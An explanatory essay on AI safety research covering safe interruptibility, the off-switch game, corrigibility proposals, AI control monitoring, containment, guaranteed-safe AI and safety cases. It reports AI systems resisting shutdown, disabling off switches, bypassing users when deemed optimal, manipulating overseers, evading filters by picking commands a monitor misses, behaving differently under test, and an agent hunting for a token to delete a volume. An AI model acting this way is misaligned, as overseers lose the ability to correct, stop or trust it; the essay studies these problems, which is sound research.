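The robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for fetching a box from outside, which is the more important job. It rains on half of its trips outside, and somebody has to switch the robot off and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Ignoring walking time, a trip outside is worth 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside unless it can predict the rain.

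The designers had chosen the right reward, but the rescues distorted what the robot learned because it treated them as a feature of the outdoors, like rough ground. A more capable learner might find that it gets even more reward by disabling its off switch and fetching boxes in the rain.

### Learning as if nobody had pressed the button

Interruptibility means that being stopped or overridden does not teach a system to avoid or seek interruption. In Orseau and Armstrong's formal version, the button temporarily replaces the robot's policy $\pi$ with an interruption policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, such as "stop moving". The robot then behaves according to

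$$\theta I\,\pi^{\text{INT}} + (1-\theta I)\,\pi,$$

where $I$ is 1 when somebody presses the button and 0 otherwise, and $\theta$ is the probability that the button works. The robot is safely interruptible if, despite all the interruptions, $\pi$ eventually becomes as good as the best policy for a world in which nobody interrupts again. The definition also requires $\theta$ to approach 1.

The button can't work every time from the start, because a robot that people always stop at the door never learns what is outside. One schedule that satisfies the theorems is $\theta_t = 1 - 1/\ln t$, under which the button still fails on about 7% of presses after a million steps. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) points out that such schedules are slow because they allow for an operator who presses the button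 at every step. If the operator pressed it less often, the button could become reliable much sooner.

Whether a robot is safely interruptible depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, which brings reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, they move the old estimate towards a new target:

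$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'_{\text{taken}}).$$

Suppose the warehouse robot has just gone outside, where fetching a box is worth 1 and being switched off is worth 0. Q-learning always uses the 1, because fetching is the best action. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes, so it uses 1 on dry trips and 0 on wet ones, when the robot is switched off, and it undervalues going outside as a result. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa is not. Their fix, Safe-Sarsa, draws the next action in the update from the robot's own policy, even when somebody has forced the robot to take a different action.

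The training data must also record the override as a separate action. If a rainy trip goes into the data as "fetched a box, reward 0", Q-learning also learns that fetching boxes yields little reward.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to any system that changes an agent's actions, including safety filters. Algorithms that evaluate the agent's own choices ignore the changes. Algorithms that look for the policy with the highest total reward can learn to avoid them, for example by steering towards places where nobody can intervene or by choosing actions that don't trigger the filter. But a robot trained with an algorithm that ignores changes also fails to avoid damage to itself, and if its arm breaks, it keeps choosing actions as though the arm still worked.

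The proofs that Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa are safely interruptible assume a finite number of states and a system that repeatedly tries every action in every state. Safe exploration is supposed to prevent a system from trying every action. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments, reports that policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, are not safely interruptible as they stand, although a simple change sometimes makes them so. Stopping an AI agent teaches it nothing unless its developer later trains on the recorded session.

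A system that ignores interruptions also fails to prepare for the predictable ones. If a robot's owner switches it off at 2 a.m. every night, the robot should put down its load beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong left such scheduled interruptions as an open problem.

### When one car learns from another's interruptions

Making each machine safely interruptible is not enough when several learn together. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Both cars earn reward for going fast and lose some for getting too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate. Adam's brakes still work, but he can't safely slow down for snow.

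El Mhamdi and colleagues use a definition suited to groups: interruptions must not affect how any car updates its estimates from a given situation and set of actions. Q-learning meets this condition if every car can observe all the others' actions. It fails the condition if each car knows only its own actions, because a car then mistakes the effects of another car's interruption for a feature of the road.

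The remedy is to signal to every car whenever someone interrupts one of them, so that all the cars can discard that step from their training data. Discarding data can itself mislead a learner. If people always interrupted a car just after it reached a certain street, deleting those steps would make the street appear unreachable. The proof avoids this by assuming that interruptions don't depend on the outcome of the step.

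Discarding steps also wastes more data as the group grows. If people independently interrupt each car on 1% of steps, a group of 100 cars can keep about 37% of its steps, but a group of 1,000 can keep only about one in 23,000.

### Why would a robot leave its off switch alone?

A machine that can plan can work out that being switched off would prevent it from finishing its task, even if it has never been interrupted. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when such a machine would still have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

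In their game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is $U$. The person knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. It can act at once, bypassing the switch, which is worth $E[U]$ on average. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait. A rational overseer then allows the action if $U$ is positive and switches the robot off if $U$ is negative, so waiting is worth $E[\max(U,0)]$. This is never worse than the alternatives:

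$$E[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[U],\,0).$$

This is true because $\max(U,0)$ is at least $U$ and at least 0 for every value of $U$, so its average is at least the average of $U$ and at least 0.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting without deferring has an expected value of $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$. Deferring has an expected value of $0.8 \times 10 = 8$, because the overseer stops the action whenever it would do harm. A robot that aims to benefit the person therefore does better by leaving the off switch alone. If the robot were certain that the action was good, deferring and acting would have the same expected value.

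The argument depends on the robot treating the overseer's decision as evidence about $U$. If it regarded being switched off as a random event unrelated to $U$, waiting could never be better than both of the other options.

It also depends on the overseer's judgement. As an illustration, suppose the overseer approves every good action but stops only 13.6% of the bad ones, like the testers in Anthropic's study. Deferring is now worth

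$$8 - 0.2 \times 0.864 \times 20 \approx 4.5.$$

The advantage of deferring over acting alone has shrunk from 4 to about 0.5, so the robot should act alone if the burden of asking exceeds that. If the overseer stops a share $c$ of the bad actions and wrongly refuses a share $f$ of the good ones, the advantage of deferring is $4c - 8f$. When the overseer stops 13.6% of the bad actions, deferring is worse than acting alone if the overseer also refuses more than 6.8% of the good ones.

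A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes from its overseer. If the probability that the action is good rises from 0.8 to 0.99, this overseer can refuse no more than about 0.3% of good actions before the robot does better by acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also showed that a robot that is certain of $U$ has no reason to defer to anyone who might choose wrongly. Refusing to defer is sometimes desirable. In their example, a car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

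When the robot's belief about $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they found that the advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi_H'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C),$$

where $\pi_H(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action of value $U$, $\pi_H'$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring gains value when the robot is uncertain and the person's approval rises steeply with the value of the action. It loses value when the person often overrules a robot that has good reason for its guess.

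A designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because the robot couldn't then choose useful actions to propose. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the game to an overseer who communicates preferences imperfectly, and similarly concludes that a robot without uncertainty will disable its switch when the overseer can make mistakes.

### What if the robot's model of people is wrong?

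The most serious objection is that the game makes obedience depend on the part of the robot that may be faulty. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which an action is worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half. The robot doesn't know which kind of person it serves, so a shutdown order should help it find out. But in one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, and the robot calculates values of 2 and 54. Continuing then looks better than shutting down for both kinds of people, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and continues.

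In 5% of cases, such a robot meets somebody it harms, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No case brings a gain of more than 2, so the overall average is negative. A switch that always works, whatever the robot calculates, raises the average to 0.9 if the person uses it well. Carey argues that people need a shutdown button most when every other safeguard has failed, so it should depend on one small, verified component rather than on the robot's whole model of human preferences. But even a hard-wired switch fails if the robot can avoid the situations where the switch works.

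*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly recommends shutdown mechanisms outside an AI agent's reasoning, with ways to slow, pause or isolate the agent before ending its work. Whoever controls the computer system should also undo the agent's effects where necessary, since stopping an agent doesn't restore a deleted file.

Some errors in a robot's model make it more obedient, which partly answers Carey. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) found that a robot obeys too little when its model leaves out something people care about, and obeys more when the model includes irrelevant features. Designers can therefore make the robot err towards obedience by including more features in its model. This doesn't correct a sign error, and nobody can easily check that a model includes everything that matters.

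A robot may also know things that its overseer doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has obtained code to delete some files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

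| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks without revealing what kind of code it has, the user should approve only on version 2.0, and the average value is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. Bypassing the user is therefore sometimes optimal, even though the user is rational and the assistant has the same goal.

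Telling the user everything the assistant knows removes this reason to bypass oversight. But Garber and colleagues proved that giving the user only some of the missing information can make the assistant defer less often. Informative approval prompts are therefore useful for the assistant's incentives as well as the user's judgement, but a slightly more informative prompt may not be enough.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that in their game the robot can learn about $U$ only from the person at the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when a person with limited time should oversee an agent, which is closer to the problem of permission prompts. Its approach, unlike theirs, doesn't depend on uncertainty about preferences.

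### Can designers build in a willingness to be corrected?

Interruptibility is one part of a broader property called corrigibility. A corrigible system lets the people responsible for it correct, alter or shut it down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the term, also requires that the system not deceive its programmers, that it repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and that any new systems it builds be corrigible too.

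"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) argues that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to resist correction, since the system is less likely to achieve that goal if somebody switches it off or gives it a different one. Penalties for deception or for blocking a shutdown button don't remove that reason, and the system can still gain by finding a method the penalties don't cover. The paper therefore looks for a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, under which the system would gain nothing by resisting.

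The obvious design scores ordinary work with one function, $U_N$, until somebody presses the shutdown button, then switches to another, $U_S$, that rewards shutting down. Suppose the work is worth 10. If shutting down is worth 2, the system gains by preventing the press. If shutting down is worth 15, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming.

Soares and colleagues tried to balance the two with utility indifference, an idea that Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed for an AI whose overseer sits with a finger on a detonator. After a press, the system receives $U_S + f(a)$, where $a$ is its earlier action and

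$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}, a].$$

The correction makes the outcome worth the same to the system, on average, whether or not somebody presses the button. The system shuts down when the button is pressed, and it won't give up even a tiny amount of value to make a press more or less likely. The design still fails in two ways.

It gives the system no reason to build other machines that can be stopped. Suppose the system is writing software for the cranes on a building site. Making the cranes respond to the shutdown button takes a little extra work, which lowers $U_N$. Cranes that ignored the button would make a shutdown much worse according to $U_S$, but $f$ compensates the system for that loss, so the system skips the extra work.

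The design also rewards the system for pressing its own button when it gets bad news. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. If the system builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the average value without a press is 10. After a press, $f$ gives the system that same value. The system therefore prefers to build the arm, although the arm doesn't change how the coin lands.

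Soares and colleagues thought a different way of calculating the correction might fix the coin problem, but they had no solution for the cranes. They also found it hard to define a safe shutdown for a system controlling heavy machinery. They concluded that the problem was wide open.

*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving a system the goal of being shut down, so that it switches itself off if it escapes human control. The system might still manipulate people into shutting it down, a risk the paper treats as less serious than Soares and colleagues did.

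*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) changes the incentives more directly. Suppose a robot is heading for a target and may receive a shutdown order on the way. Going straight there and refusing the order is worth 10, making a detour to block the order is worth 9, and going straight there and obeying is worth 5 (invented figures). Hudson first lets the robot refuse orders without penalty, so the detour has no benefit. The new reward then values each action as if the robot were going to refuse, and adds a small bonus $\delta$ for obeying. Going straight and obeying is now worth $10 + \delta$, more than any other choice.

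This approach meets four of the five conditions that Soares and colleagues set for a utility function, and an extension covers new systems that the robot builds. It worked in small simulated grid worlds. However, blocking an order must leave the robot at least slightly worse off, because otherwise the robot has no reason not to block it.

Another proposal is to train agents to have no preference between long and short runs, so that they gain nothing by delaying shutdown. Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this can make agents much less useful. If a short run offers one coin and a longer run offers 100, such an agent chooses each half the time and collects about 50 coins on average.

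Whether that drawback is worth accepting depends on how strongly systems would otherwise resist interruption. Thorstad argues that a system can prefer to keep working and still prefer to stop when asked, just as a well-trained dog drops food on command. In recent tests, some leading language models resisted shutdown in the middle of a task. Clear instructions to allow shutdown greatly reduced this resistance but didn't always eliminate it.

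## How do these problems relate to the wider AI safety research agendas?

In 2015 Russell and colleagues applied their four headings of verification, validity, security and control first to the machines of the time, and then to systems that might one day outperform people at most mental tasks. They argued, without claiming that such systems were likely, that some research on them was worthwhile if the chance was more than negligible, just as people insure their homes against fires they don't expect.

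The new difficulty for verification was a machine that rewrites itself. Suppose a robot can replace its planner with a faster one, and both planners act only after proving an action safe in the same formal system, $T$. Before switching, the robot needs to prove that everything $T$ proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, from 1955, if a system like $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $P$, then $P$ is true", it also proves $P$. If $T$ proved that conditional for every statement $P$, it would prove every statement, including the false ones. A consistent $T$ therefore can't give the robot this assurance. This limit is closely related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

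The robot could reason in a stronger formal system than the new planner uses, but then each generation of planner would have a weaker system than the one before. The obstacle matters for a machine that has to justify an open-ended series of successors by itself. It doesn't affect people who verify a fixed network from outside, and it doesn't rule out proofs of particular facts, such as that the new planner never commands a speed above 2 metres a second.

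As part of security research, Russell and colleagues suggested studying "containers" for systems that might misbehave. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues argued that nobody can guarantee containment of a superintelligent system, because it could run any program, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will do harm. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's CSER, points out that some programs are entirely predictable, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. The theorem rules out a checker that settles every case, but an engineer can still use one that settles some cases and rejects the rest. In 2026 containment failed for a much simpler reason when Anthropic's models reached real companies through an internet connection that somebody had left open.

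The article's section on control extends the worry about off switches to resources and information, which a system has reason to gather because they are useful for almost any goal. The long-term half of the article has no section on exploration, but on this view a capable system would explore for its own purposes, whether or not its designers had told it to.

### What later agendas kept

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revised the lists of 2015 and 2016 under the headings of robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety. It split verification into certifying that small changes to an input can't change a model's answer, and searching models for backdoors and for abilities their developers didn't know about. It made human takeover part of monitoring. Operators need accurate confidence estimates to know when to override a model, and few enough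 false alarms that they keep responding to the real ones.

Exploration no longer had its own heading in the agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues. Only a call for agents that obey constraints and prefer reversible actions remained, under "unintended consequences". They rated that problem as highly neglected but gave it their lowest score for tractability.

The laboratories' agendas moved further from these problems. In April 2025 Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sorts harm into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The paper concentrates on the first two and mostly leaves mistakes to ordinary safety engineering. A mistake is harm that the system didn't know it would cause, which describes most of the accidents with robots and coding agents. Anthropic's recommended research directions, published in January 2025, have headings for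 monitoring and oversight but none for safe exploration or formal proof.

Both laboratories do include AI control, methods that should work even if a model is trying to get around them. In a 2023 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, a strong model that might plant backdoors wrote code, a weaker but trusted model rated how suspicious each program looked, and people inspected the most suspicious ones. This combines a safety filter with a human fallback, but it assumes the model may be causing harm deliberately, whereas the robot researchers were trying to prevent accidents.

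The first Singapore Consensus, produced by an international panel in May 2025, divided AI safety research into risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems and control after deployment. The 2026 edition puts the mechanism for human takeover in the surrounding computer system rather than in the agent. The government programme most devoted to proof is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million effort by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

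Exploration probably faded from these agendas because a language model that writes a harmful answer during training usually harms nobody, since only the training software reads it. Exploration becomes dangerous again when a model acts on live systems, or when a fleet of robots keeps learning after deployment.

### Are today's accidents a small version of a larger problem?

Some researchers think the practical safety problems of current systems are continuous with the risks from future ones. Hendrycks and colleagues listed 12 research problems and, in their opinion, progress on each would reduce both future risks and at least one kind of present risk. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) adds practical reasons to start early. It cites an estimate, from a report for the US Department of Defense, that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's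 development. It also argues that in a crisis people use whatever ideas and tools already exist. Google DeepMind's agenda assumes that AI abilities won't make large jumps relative to the computing power and effort put into them, which would mean that tests on one model give some warning about the next.

*Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) gave the continuity view a mathematical form. A catastrophe is an event so bad it must not happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles an hour on a residential street and hitting somebody. Before the car drives, a judge can label any imagined record of observations and actions as catastrophic or not. Once the car is on the road, there is no time to consult the judge, and a single catastrophe counts as failure.

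Training then becomes a game in which an adversary invents situations, the learner responds, and the adversary wins if the judge calls the result a catastrophe. Each failure goes into the learner's training data with a reward of −1. The learner acts in the real world only after the adversary has failed $N$ times in a row. If the adversary could search every possible situation, a competent learner would eventually stop losing. That search takes exponentially long, so a real adversary has to guess where the failures are, as in adversarial testing of a finished system.

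The model also requires that at least one policy avoids catastrophe whatever happens. A comment published with the essay points out that no such policy exists if the judge looks only at outcomes, because some environments produce a disaster regardless of what the learner does. The judge therefore has to assess the learner's decisions.

Around the start of 2020, Evan Hubinger linked exploration to corrigibility. He called a system "exploration corrigible" if it actively looks for information that would help people correct its goal. Some robots explore at random, but a capable system may decide for itself what to investigate, and it will investigate whatever helps its current goal. Suppose a system was trained to reach the end of a maze, where there was always a green arrow. If it learned to seek the arrow, then in a new maze with the arrow elsewhere, it may explore to find the arrow faster,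 but it has no reason to find out whether its designers wanted it to reach the arrow or the exit.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, objected that this was a separate problem and shouldn't share a name with safe exploration, which is about preventing accidents. In the training methods they were discussing, code written by engineers decides how a learner explores from one attempt to the next. The objection is a good one for most robots but weaker for AI agents, which choose their own experiments. The PocketOS agent, for example, searched through files until it found a token that let it continue, but never tried to find out whether the company's founder wanted a volume deleted.

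*Simplifying Corrigibility* treats part of the corrigibility problem as a safe exploration problem. In the essay, building a second AI that resists correction is like steering an asteroid into the Earth, because both are disastrous, irreversible actions that a safe explorer should avoid. This is tidy, but it is still difficult to recognise a harmful action before taking it.

### Two arguments against continuity

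The more serious argument is that a system that can predict its overseers poses a different problem from one that makes mistakes. Christiano partly agrees. He writes that a human judge is good enough for weak systems, but that a powerful system might take a catastrophic action that looks harmless. He proposes a judge made up of people and AI that together are more competent than the system being trained, which assumes that somebody can build such a team.

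Anthropic's filter for coding agents blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the company's test, so it should stop most of the errors that an agent makes at random. But an agent that wanted to do damage and knew which commands the filter missed could use only those, and the 89% figure would be almost useless to its operators. A second filter would help only if it caught the commands that such an agent would choose.

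Even systems that aren't very intelligent can behave differently when they are watched. Hendrycks and colleagues mention simple digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" during monitoring and behaved differently afterwards. Volkswagen's engineers built cars to evade emissions tests. Recent language models often recognise tests too, so this part of the problem already exists, which is a reason to study it on current systems.

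The other argument is that companies will fix everyday failures anyway, so safety researchers should work on something else. *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* (Shah, 2020) summarises interviews with four optimistic researchers, including Christiano and Shah himself. They thought sudden jumps in ability were unlikely and expected machine learning researchers to fix problems as evidence of them appeared.

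This works best for failures that are frequent, visible and costly to the company responsible. Railway added its deletion delay within weeks of losing a customer's database. It works less well when competition rewards haste. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Boeing's 737 MAX, whose unsafe design led to two crashes that killed 346 people. Even a company with a strong incentive may not fix a problem on the first attempt. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes again after a software update meant to prevent it.

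To find out which safety problems general progress in AI will solve, Hendrycks and Mazeika propose measuring whether a method improves safety more than a general gain in ability would. For example, networks that classify photographs more accurately also tend to be better at detecting unfamiliar ones, so a better detection score may come from a better classifier. The comparison is also necessary for AI agents, since the GPT-5 family got worse at recognizing when to stop as it got better at completing tasks.

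### What transferred to language models

Constrained optimisation transferred most directly to language models. In 2023 Dai and colleagues at Peking University, whose research group also built the robot benchmark Safety-Gymnasium, trained a language model using the same kind of constraint as a robot's safety budget. One network, trained on people's judgements, scored how helpful each answer was, and another scored how harmful it was. A Lagrange multiplier increased the penalty for harm when answers were too harmful. After three rounds, the share of harmful responses to their test prompts had fallen from about 53% to 2.5%.

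An average cost budget has the same weakness here, and the cost is now a trained network's estimate, which is less reliable than a collision sensor's reading.

Methods that keep a robot safe from its first step haven't transferred in any comparable way. The Mars rover relied on steepness changing gradually from one cell to the next, but the effects of computer commands can change abruptly. One misplaced space can turn a command that deletes a folder into one that deletes everything on the disk. Without a measure of distance under which nearby commands do similar harm, a system can't infer whether an untried command is safe from the commands it has already run.

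Safety filters have been adapted from robots to coding agents, but without the theorems that guarantee safety. A robot's filter uses equations to predict what an action will do. No such equations exist for what a coding agent's command will do to a company, so the agent's filter relies on a trained model's judgement.

Daniel Ziegler's group also tried something close to Christiano's game, as he described in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP. One model had to continue a story without anybody getting hurt, and a second model filtered out violent continuations. According to the group's paper, the filter cut the share of violent continuations on ordinary prompts from about 2.4% to 0.003%. After the filter was trained on attacks, contractors without special tools needed 44 minutes on average to find a failure, up from 20. This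 is real progress for everyday use, but it is nowhere near "not even once" when somebody is looking for failures.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing can never give enough confidence in very capable systems, and that developers should have to provide quantitative guarantees. Their 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. The proposal has three parts:

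- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, including how uncertain those effects are.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Without a world model, a verifier can prove that a network outputs "brake" but not that the car will stop before it reaches a child. The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each proposed plan without examining the network.

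World models are rated from Level 0, where there is no model, to Level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can interpret, such as the network that generated runway images for the taxiing aircraft. At Level 3, experts audit the whole model, and at Level 4, a proof connects it to the laws of physics. Specifications have a separate scale. Level 1 relies on the intuitions of human judges, Level 3 uses hand-written rules for limited properties, and Level 7 covers everything people might want.

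People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring safety in every case, without predicting which will happen. Suppose a toddler can run in any direction at 2 metres a second, and a robot moving at 1 metre a second needs half a second and 25 centimetres to stop. The robot must start braking whenever the toddler is within 1.25 metres. This guarantee is simple and convincing, but the robot would hardly move in a crowded lobby.

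An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy proved safe over $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

A 99% guarantee over a million steps requires $\varepsilon$ to be at most about one in 100 million. By the rule of three, confirming that by observation would take about 300 million steps without a model error. The bound is pessimistic, since most modelling errors hurt nobody. Even so, the need for testing has moved from the policy to the world model. This helps somewhat, because engineers can test one model and reuse it for many policies. But a policy may score well in the model by exploiting places where the model is too optimistic, so errors found on ordinary data can understate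 the risk.

They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then accurate world models must be possible. That is plausible, but it only shows that the AI could have such a model. People would still need one they can read and check.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of the proposal's authors, names two criticisms as the most substantial. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that the proposal leaves a problem unsolved and has "just moved it around a bit", because somebody must still show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means working out directly what could go wrong. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that engineers have known the practical limits of proofs about real systems for decades, and doubts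 that proofs will give strong protection against major AI threats soon.

In a reply to Dickson, Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, agrees that the transition would be very hard. He proposes designing systems so that people can prove them safe, instead of trying to verify whatever developers build. This is the strongest reply, and engineers already design aircraft controllers this way. It doesn't help much with a language model that has access to a company's email, where nobody has written down what counts as harm.

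Recent research focuses on the world model itself. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate prediction alone doesn't make a model safe to plan with. For example, a model could predict what happens in a kitchen correctly 99.9% of the time and be wrong mainly about boiling water. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that explore to improve a predictive model while building a simplified version that a verifier can analyse. This would connect exploration to verification, since each discovery could extend what the verifier can prove. The paper is a research plan, but it builds on existing methods for measuring the error in such simplified models.

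### Do cheap proofs change the balance?

Proofs used to take a great deal of labour. The operating-system kernel seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C code, but its proof ran to some 200,000 lines and the whole project took around 20 person-years. In 2026, AI systems wrote computer-checked proofs of theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so labour is now less of an obstacle.

A small program can check every step of a formal proof, but nothing comparable can check whether the specification is right. Suppose an AI proves that an agent never deletes a volume without confirmation. The proof can be valid even if the agent can confirm its own request. Ammann (2026) acknowledges in *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis*, the current plan for ARIA's programme, that as proofs become easier to produce, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit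 carefully.

The benefit therefore depends on how much of the work is proof. Suppose verifying a piece of software takes 18 years of proving and 2 years of writing specifications and assumptions, while verifying a household robot takes 5 years of proving and 15 years of modelling homes and people. If AI did all the proving, it would save 90% of the work on the software but only 25% on the robot. AI can also help draft models and specifications, but a person still has to decide whether they are right.

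ARIA's programme has changed course in a way that fits this calculation. It originally planned to show that AI could run physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA has since dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. But ARIA says it changed course because AI advanced faster than it expected and because it no longer thought developers would keep high-risk systems from open release. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

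The change is bad news for anyone who hoped for guaranteed safe household robots soon, but it could help with AI agents. For example, a proof that a test environment has no route to the internet is narrow but useful. Ammann points out that anyone relying on a proof also needs evidence that it describes the system actually running. A proof about the intended network settings wouldn't have helped Anthropic, because the real settings were different.

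Ammann's plan still includes physical systems as a later goal. One design has a main controller, a monitor that checks it during operation, and a backup controller that can take over, and a single proof covers all three. This design closely resembles the robot that falls back on a cautious policy, and software does the job that a human operator did in Tempe.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Britain began requiring offshore oil operators to provide safety cases after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of advanced AI to provide them too. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

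A safety case can combine proof, tests and human fallback because each supports a different claim. Suppose a company wants to show that its delivery robot drives into somebody on fewer than one trip in a million, and that the robot meets one person per trip. These figures are invented:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| If either sensor detects a person and the brakes work as specified, the robot stops in time | Proof about the safety filter |
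| The main sensor misses fewer than 1 person in 10,000 | 30,000 encounters without a miss |
| The backup sensor misses fewer than 1 in 100 of the people the main sensor misses | 300 staged encounters with the main sensor covered, without a miss |
| After a near miss, staff stop the whole fleet within an hour | Unannounced drills |

Multiplying the two miss rates gives one in a million. Each test supports its claim with 95% confidence, so both claims hold with at least 90% confidence. The company needed 30,300 encounters, whereas testing the overall claim directly would take three million trips without a collision. The staff get no credit for braking, because they couldn't react in time. People can do the staff's job in an hour.

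The argument is weakest in the third row. Covering the main sensor doesn't reproduce the conditions in which that sensor fails on its own. If the main sensor misses people in dark clothing at night, the backup may miss them too. If the backup fails in one in ten such cases, the robot would hit somebody once in 100,000 trips, which is ten times the limit. A reviewer can find this problem because the company had to write the claim down.

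In 2024 Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments a developer could make that an advanced AI system is safe into four kinds: it can't cause a catastrophe, control measures would stop it, it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. The argument from inability is the easiest to support with tests, but it stops working as systems become more capable. The argument from control needs evidence that the measures work against a system trying to defeat them. Trustworthiness is the hardest to show, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during tests. Google DeepMind's safety framework now calls for an argument of this sort, known as a safety case, before the company releases a model that reaches certain levels of dangerous ability.

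Writing a safety case doesn't make a system safe. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found in 2009 that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. An AI developer that wants to release its product is also tempted to assume that it is safe, so somebody else needs enough access to check the argument and the authority to reject it. The case should also state which events would invalidate it. For a driverless taxi, one such event could be entering a closed freeway lane again after the company has said that it fixed the problem.
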